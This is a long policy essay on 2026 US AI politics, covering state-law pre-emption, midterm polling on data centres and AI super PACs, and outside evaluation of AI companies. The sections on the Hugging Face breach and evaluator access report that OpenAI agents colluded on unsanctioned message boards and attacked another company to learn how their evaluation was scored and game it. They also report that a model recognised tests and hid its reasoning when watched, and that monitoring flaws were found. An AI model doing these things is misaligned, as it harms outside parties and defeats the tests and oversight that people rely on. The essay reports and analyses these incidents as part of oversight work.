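State officials gave Congress a nonpartisan reason to hesitate. On 16 June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They are insiders in their own state governments but outsiders in Washington. They know which laws pre-emption would displace, and members of Congress can't easily dismiss them as activists.

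A very wide coalition of outside groups stood alongside them. Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood* describes an alliance of AI safety groups with child safety groups, labour unions and populists of the left and right. That breadth helps explain why a proposal from Republican leaders lost nearly every Republican vote in the Senate.

The industry's case against state laws is about cost and consistency. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed out at a panel on 1 December that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it. He said small firms would suffer most. CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 depends on its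 own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. At the same panel, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

The coalition's breadth also made it harder to accept a deal. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-wrote the June draft. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, the industry would have got pre-emption of many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to one of the campaign networks, ran advertisements against Trahan that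 linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety provisions.

Leicht thinks this choice had serious drawbacks. Most members of the coalition would never accept pre-emption in exchange for rules on frontier models, so the safety groups could not bargain without losing their allies. He also fears that politicians will stop proposing compromises if they expect to be attacked for them. But he concedes that this draft was unlikely to pass anyway.

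The safety groups were betting that waiting would bring a better offer, and so far it has. Seven weeks after the draft, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Then on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let any state law stronger than the federal one survive, an arrangement known as floor pre-emption. Outside pressure preceded both steps, but the election is a simpler explanation for the second. It gave Democrats control of the House, so Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to pass a bill there. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The better offer may be harder to enact, since Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto the result.

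The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left states free to protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchasing. It would have stopped them from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main tools of frontier safety law. Under that version, California could not have passed most of the rules that Newsom's expert panel recommended in November. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, told the December panel that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The coalition that protects state AI laws may therefore be least committed to the ones that cover frontier models.

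### Many voters worry, few vote on it

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey in which 65% of American adults opposed a data centre in their community. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a later poll that put the figure at 72%.

Polls that asked voters to rank issues gave a different result. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that the economy came first in October. It came first again on election day, when about four in ten voters named it and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The exit poll published by CBS News (2026) ranked the same two issues highest.

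| Poll, 2026 | Concern | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| August, 1,000 adults | 65% oppose a local data centre | No ranking reported |
| October, Pew Research Center | No AI figure reported | Economy first |
| Just before the election, two polls | 72% oppose a local AI data centre | Living costs well ahead of AI |
| Election day, exit poll | 76% oppose a local data centre; two-thirds expect AI to harm society more than help it | Economy first, democracy second |
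| After the election, Cygnal | Voters put AI companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on | AI last, at 1% |

In the exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

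Both figures can be right because the polls asked different questions. The exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial, and nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Cygnal made people choose what mattered most, so its very low figure is the better guide to salience. The exit poll also asked about data centres, while Cygnal asked about AI. Several networks and the Associated Press paid for the same exit poll, so the NBC and CBS results probably come from the same interviews and don't confirm each other.

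Politicians care about how many votes an issue would change, which lies between these two numbers. Suppose 23 of every 100 voters call data centres crucial, but 21 of them would have chosen the same candidate anyway. If the other two switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by four points, enough to decide a close race but not a safe one. No poll measured how many voters switched.

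These polls can't show whether salience has risen since 2023, because all of them come from the last few months of 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey goes back to 2023 but doesn't measure salience. Concern seems to have grown during 2026, as people reacted to data centre construction and a series of AI-enabled hacks, according to NDTV Profit. Some of the apparent rise in the table from 65% to 72% to 76% may come from who answered, because the first figure is for all adults and the last is for people who voted.

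### What the backlash was about

Voters were clearest in local ballot contests over data centres, where the opposing side won 40 of 41. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. But 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they varied in content, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026). Local contests also tend to take place where someone wants to build, so their voters have more reason to care than most Americans.

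When people in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, the most common reason was environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%). A voter who objects to the water a data centre uses would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere, and has no particular reason to want incident reporting or an outside audit.

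Some people who worked on the election think data centres stand for a larger fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said they represent voters' anxiety about losing their jobs, although he has an interest in that reading. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres, but he accepts that worries about electricity and water are reasonable. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and said nobody works there. The exit poll partly supports this view, since far more voters expect AI to do harm than volunteered distrust of AI as a reason in August. None of these polls asked about losing control of advanced models.

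The evidence therefore best fits a rise in the salience of AI during 2026 that mainly concerned data centres, household costs and jobs, with frontier safety a small part of it. It is harder to say whether this salience is volatile. Data centres remain in a neighbourhood after news coverage fades, so opposition to them may last longer than alarm about a hack. That would help campaigners for frontier safety only if they could persuade these voters that the two problems are connected.

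Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", but then promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only". After the election, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on building data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. Prices and anger at Trump would have hurt Republicans even without the data centre issue, and two-thirds of voters blamed Trump for high prices. The August survey found that opponents of data centres leaned Democratic even after adjusting for party and ideology, but some may have opposed them because Trump championed them.

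### Two networks and their results

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). They aimed to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties so that Congress would be afraid to cross the industry. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has an arm for each party and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it.

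| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; other safety advocates; money from Anthropic to an associated nonprofit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
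| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races uncalled in early November | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The donor figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The results come from NDTV Profit. Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million from all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. The two networks' totals add up to $117 million, so they probably include spending that the tracker left out, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

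Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. Suppose, using invented odds, that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without help and the other eight each had a 50% chance. About 43 would have won if the network had spent nothing, slightly more than actually did. A win rate measures how well a donor picks likely winners. To measure influence, we would need to estimate how much the money changed each candidate's chances and what the winners did differently afterwards.

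Close races are more informative, but the networks mostly avoided them in the autumn. By 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries. In the largest late expenditure, groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

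Public First could point to two winners who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Its money may not have decided either race, but their election gives opponents of pre-emption two House members who know in detail what pre-emption would displace.

### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In June he ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district and came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

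Leading the Future had shown that a legislator who wrote a state AI law could face an expensive opposing campaign. In Wolton's model, that kind of threat shrinks a bill before anyone campaigns against it. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry removed an expert without electing an opponent of regulation. Leicht says Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start. If that is right, Bores might have lost even if the industry had spent nothing.

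Leicht thinks the race shows that a prominent campaign by one side attracts counter-spending that can cancel it at a fraction of the cost, and that big fights frighten politicians away from the subject. He says congressional leaders had encouraged members to take no position on AI. The operatives defended supporting Bores by arguing that Leading the Future would otherwise have gained a reputation for ending its critics' careers. By November that reputation was weaker. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

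Leading the Future's spending also did not guarantee that the candidates it backed would support its funders' positions. Byron Donalds won Florida's governorship with its help and then came out for state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Leading the Future's spokesman responded to the election results by noting that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold makes a federal safety law easy to block, but Leading the Future needs 60 votes too, because only a federal statute can securely establish the national rulebook it wants. While neither side has 60 votes, state laws stay in force, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

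### When companies pay for outside pressure

Both networks are outsiders to Congress because they press it through elections, but their backers also have inside access, since AI companies and their investors lobby members directly. Neither network is an outsider to the companies whose leaders fund it. Public First can support a law that binds Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to accept one, but it would find it much harder to campaign against the release of an Anthropic model. Private politics therefore still needs outsiders whom no AI company funds.

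Company ties don't always make a group timid. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, attacked Trahan's draft more fiercely than a cautious company might have liked. But the ties make a group easier for opponents to attack. Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One summarised the industry's message to politicians as "You can regulate us" but "don't really". Leicht expects a left-wing populist to avoid any safety group with ties to AI companies, even one she strongly agrees with. He recommends many separate groups with different funders, particularly because employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their firms go public. Some of them will then fund outside campaigns while still working at those companies.

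OpenAI's staff have already influenced this kind of spending. Greg Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he withdrew the second gift after many employees objected following the Bores race. Employees had access to Brockman that Public First lacked, and the public fight over Bores had given them something specific to object to. This looks like complementarity, but the concession was also easy to make, because Brockman kept the money and gave no rival an advantage.

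Brockman might also have changed his mind without his staff's influence, since the bad publicity about the money was reason enough to stop donating. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he wouldn't donate again. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows what outside groups can do without company-funded super PACs. It came a month before Leading the Future launched and longer before Public First existed, so neither network's money can account for it. It also came before the data centre backlash and hacks of 2026. The coalition that later blocked the three-year freeze was largely the one that had formed against the moratorium, with state officials and members of Congress from both parties on the inside. That coalition could stop a bill when AI was a low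 priority for voters, but it has yet to pass one.

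## Outside investigators after the Hugging Face breach

Voters can judge a data centre by looking at it or at their electricity bill, but hardly anyone can judge why an AI agent attacked another company, and the few who can need records that only the developer holds. That problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

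The victim therefore made the breach public, but OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about why it happened.

### Who saw the records

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, the only people who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

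OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave, investigate. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher under contract to METR, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of their report.

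The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mainly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI later said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators couldn't look into either. They also couldn't run the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

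The outside investigators needed more than access to the files. The three of them could not read all the material by hand in the time they had, so they relied on AI models to analyse it, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt's evidence suggests that the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. OpenAI supplied the computing for the analysis, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000 at list prices. A campaign group with the same files would probably have lacked the skill and money to interpret them.

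### What the outside reports added

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports in late August. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. The investigators also didn't check OpenAI's claims, since they hadn't seen its report before publication.

The outside investigators' main contribution was to explain why the agents acted as they did. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could trick the scoring. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These findings suggest that the breach was less an ordinary security lapse than a problem with what the agents had learned to pursue.

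In July, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The August investigation answered much of the first question but little of the second.

The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. The agreed scope restricted them more than the redactions did. Readers can easily miss limits on scope because, unlike redactions, they leave no mark in the text. Here, the investigators published a list of the excluded questions.

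### What politicians did with them

Some politicians didn't need the outside reports to call for action. On 6 August, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called for an AI "kill switch" in an article that drew on what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed about their own incidents (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI had also announced a pause in some training before the reports came out.

In September, state legislators including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores asked the companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions that month and planned a subcommittee investigation, as IAPP reported. He asked about OpenAI's reported failure to take protective measures, a subject the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. He could do so because he didn't need OpenAI's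 permission, but he also lacked the investigators' access.

Congress also heard from the investigators more directly. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, to brief senators privately on 16 September alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony two weeks later.

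The breach alone would have prompted hearings and letters. The outside investigators may have improved the questions, but nobody has shown that their work led a senator to act.

### Degrees of access

Partial insiders range from testers who get a model for a few weeks before its release to teams that work in the company's offices. The terms vary widely even among projects that METR worked on in 2026.

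| Project | What evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach | About 1,300 transcripts; some staff | Set the scope and could redact |
| Pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Allowed only a broad public summary; evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
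| Study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact any non-public information; METR could say so |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

The OpenAI pilot placed one researcher each from METR and Redwood inside the company. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI about weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a summary in October. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

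The pilot began one day after OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, so the two sides had probably arranged it earlier. Before that, a METR employee had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems for a report published in March, according to METR's *Updates*. Dario Amodei's 12 September promise of embedded evaluators, which Altman said OpenAI would match, extended something both companies had already tried.

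The new terms took a month to emerge. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and employee-level access the next day. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

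Public attention to the dispute may have helped METR win better terms, but Anthropic already had two other reasons to settle. It had committed to embedded evaluators, and in September it had signed the White House accord on outside assessment.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Evaluators fall into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. An evaluator in the middle tier sees less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, sees less still and needs approval to publish.

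OpenAI had yet to announce its own contracts with outside assessors when it fired its three safety researchers that autumn.

### The missing evidence about Anthropic

METR's next major report showed what a partial insider can find out and how little of it may reach the public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, so "roughly two" would have told readers more.

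The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the company had crossed it. An outsider with only the public report could have guessed this, but with little evidence.

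According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a companion study estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

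Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining what drives the speedup would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worries METR.

That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors. But evidence about why research is accelerating will nearly always resemble instructions for accelerating it, so the same argument could justify hiding the basis of any similar finding. The argument is much weaker as a reason to withhold the evidence from a second evaluator or a government official, who could check METR's reasoning without publishing the evidence. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according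 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators would need to see the data behind METR's analysis to repeat it.

The formal terms were a poor guide to how much Anthropic removed. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In November, Anthropic had a weaker right but used it heavily, probably because that work contained more commercially valuable information.

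McCandlish says the November study was separate from the embedded evaluator programme, so it didn't test the programme's new terms. Those terms let Anthropic remove only narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Little will have changed if Anthropic reads "architecture" as covering whatever makes research faster, but if it applies the terms strictly, it might have to leave in much of what it hid in November.

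### The testers who couldn't tell

Better publication rights don't give an evaluator power over a release. In a podcast episode arguing for slowing AI down, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) describes the tests of GPT-6 Astra before its September release. The testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When told that people were reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not judge Astra's safety, but the company released the model. This account is secondhand and doesn't name the testers.

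An inconclusive test result does not show that a model is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in use, and that the test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it as a test. If the model never recognises tests, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 1%. If it recognises them half the time and then behaves well, a pass reduces the chance only to about 6%. More tests would help if the model recognised a random half of them, but not if it always recognised the same kinds.

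Whether 6% should stop a release depends on the burden of proof. A company that stops only when it has evidence of danger will release the model, while one that requires evidence of safety will wait and may lose customers to rivals that don't. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Here the disadvantage of conceding alone weakens partial insiders much as it weakens employees.

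But the finding did give outsiders an argument. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, explains to listeners without technical training that a model that behaves well in a test may act differently afterwards, and says this is why OpenAI's assurances about Astra don't convince her. She likes safety checkpoints in principle but counts the finding against them too, because a checkpoint is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Somebody still has to explain the result accurately, but the people hearing the explanation don't need access to the model.

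### Credible demands, or cover

METR's finding about the threshold lets campaigners make a similar demand. A campaigner can ask Anthropic whether it has crossed its own threshold, and what its policy requires if it has, without understanding benchmark scores. She can cite an evaluator who saw the private report, which is harder for the company to dismiss than her own opinion. So far, the clearest examples of people using such findings have been journalists, commentators and people who already worked on AI safety, rather than protest groups.

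Outside evaluators can also shield a company from criticism. People who hear that METR works inside Anthropic may assume it would warn them about anything alarming, but its access has limits and some findings may stay secret. OpenAI mentioned its greater use of outside evaluators when it answered David Robinson's criticism. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's November study appeared. Anthropic therefore had reason to reassure investors. But METR doubted one of its central claims, which a company that only wanted such protection would hardly have welcomed.

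The earlier example of a faked safeguard shows how both effects can operate at once. Complying cost the firm 6. Faking cost 1, plus the chance of discovery times the damage from a campaign, and that damage was 7. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the truth, faking costs 2.4, so the firm fakes. An evaluator who can publish might raise that chance to 80%, in which case faking costs 6.6 and the firm complies. But if the evaluator's presence also reassures the public, reducing the damage from a campaign to 5, faking costs 5 and the firm fakes again. An evaluator who can publish only an approved summary may reassure the public without raising the chance of discovery.

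Exposure by a trusted evaluator could also do more damage than an ordinary campaign, which would help outsiders. So whether partial insiders help or undercut outsiders probably depends on the publication terms.

Evaluators can win some changes without much outside pressure. In May, before the breach, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public report in line with the updated review. But correcting a document is a far smaller concession than delaying a model, and for larger concessions evaluators depend on others to act on their findings.

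Outside investigators also depend on the company for access. METR runs on donations and received about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, so losing one company's goodwill wouldn't bankrupt it. But the companies provide the data and much of the computing, and choose which evaluators to admit. Anthropic has compared its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't replace them with examiners it prefers.

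Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's contact there, may discourage his former colleagues from sharing information.

Without any technical knowledge, campaigners could ask each company to list every outside evaluation it has begun, the questions it allowed, and its rights over publication. A veto over publication doesn't make an honest favourable review less believable, but it lets a company suppress an unfavourable one, and without such a list nobody outside would know that a review was missing.

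## The effort to slow frontier training, 2026

Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for an AI company than training its next model more slowly. During 2026 employees and protesters asked for a slower pace, and by 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for one too. Both companies held back some of their work, but neither has accepted a limit on training that it can't lift by itself.

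### From a dropped pledge to an employees' letter

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Unlike the old pledge, which applied whatever rivals did, the new policy takes into account the disadvantage of pausing alone.

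In March a campaign called Stop the AI Race, organised by Michael Trazzi, rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The campaign demanded that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did too.

On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto listing other AI executives' home addresses. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots fired at the house. They reportedly had no connection to the first man, and police released them while the investigation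 continued.

Nothing public links these events to a decision at either company, though Anthropic did move towards the March protesters' demand. By June it had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The protest could have had some influence, given the dates. But the pledge doesn't require Anthropic to slow down while even one rival refuses, so the company wouldn't have needed much persuading to make it.

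Amodei also published an essay in June calling for mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He was therefore calling for binding rules, though not yet for a slowdown, before his staff wrote their letter and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In an essay earlier in the year, he had described even a substantial slowing of the technology as untenable.

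In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

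### Why the employees wrote to Washington

The letter's stated reason for its choice of addressee is that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. In the terms of the worked example, staff can reduce c, the direct cost of a safeguard, but most of the cost of slowing training is r, the loss to rivals.

Amodei's figures give a sense of the size of r. He says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. When AI speeds up research, a company loses more progress during the same delay. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, the company now makes roughly as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve a year earlier. 80,000 Hours says that if a rival's AI could do all of its research, a one-month pause could put a company several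 months behind.

There are other reasons to ask a government. Competitors who agree to limit what they build may be breaking antitrust law, which is probably why Amodei later called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". A request to Washington places no immediate burden on employers, which made it easier for companies to endorse the letter and for senior people to sign it. Fewer companies and senior people would have backed a letter telling OpenAI to stop a particular training run.

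How much government is needed depends on what the companies actually want. Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs to one of them:

| This company's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it mainly wants to win | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it would rather everyone slowed | 2 | 1 |

A company that mainly wants to win does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only an outside rule will slow it. A company that would rather everyone slowed should slow once it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. For that kind of company, a credible promise could be enough, and staff could help make it credible. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted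 companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

Promises to slow down become less useful as the number of rivals grows. If one company can spoil a slowdown by racing, and each rival is 80% likely to keep its word, three rivals will all do so about 51% of the time and five only 33%. Even a company willing to slow down would then have a reason to ask for a law.

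### What the signatures mean

In a 2025 forum discussion, a safety researcher at a frontier company responded to a proposal that employees say publicly that governments should shut everyone down, including their own employer, and that they only do this work because others are allowed to. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, did so. The July letter had more than 20 times that many signatories, but it took a much weaker stance, so it doesn't show that his guess was wrong.

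People could sign the July letter without believing that. Amodei signed it, and he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Some signatories came closer to that view in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race, and that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. The letter doesn't record how many others would go that far, so it isn't a test of the guess.

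The researcher was doubtful because he worried that safety staff who embarrassed their company in public would look like troublemakers to the executives they were trying to influence. He preferred to argue in internal channels. Someone who had worked at two of these companies replied that quiet influence achieves little over time and may reinforce the taboo on speaking honestly. If the researcher is right, employees' public statements weaken their work inside the company, and the inside and outside roles are substitutes rather than complements.

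The July letter avoided this conflict because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with it. The signatures are less informative for the same reason, since their employees who signed were agreeing with management, while some of the employees who supported SB 1047 in 2024 were contradicting their own companies. Employees who wanted to go further than the letter spoke anonymously in the autumn.

### Two essays and an accord

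On 12 September, Amodei (2026) reversed his earlier view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, had made progress much faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face breach and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

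He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

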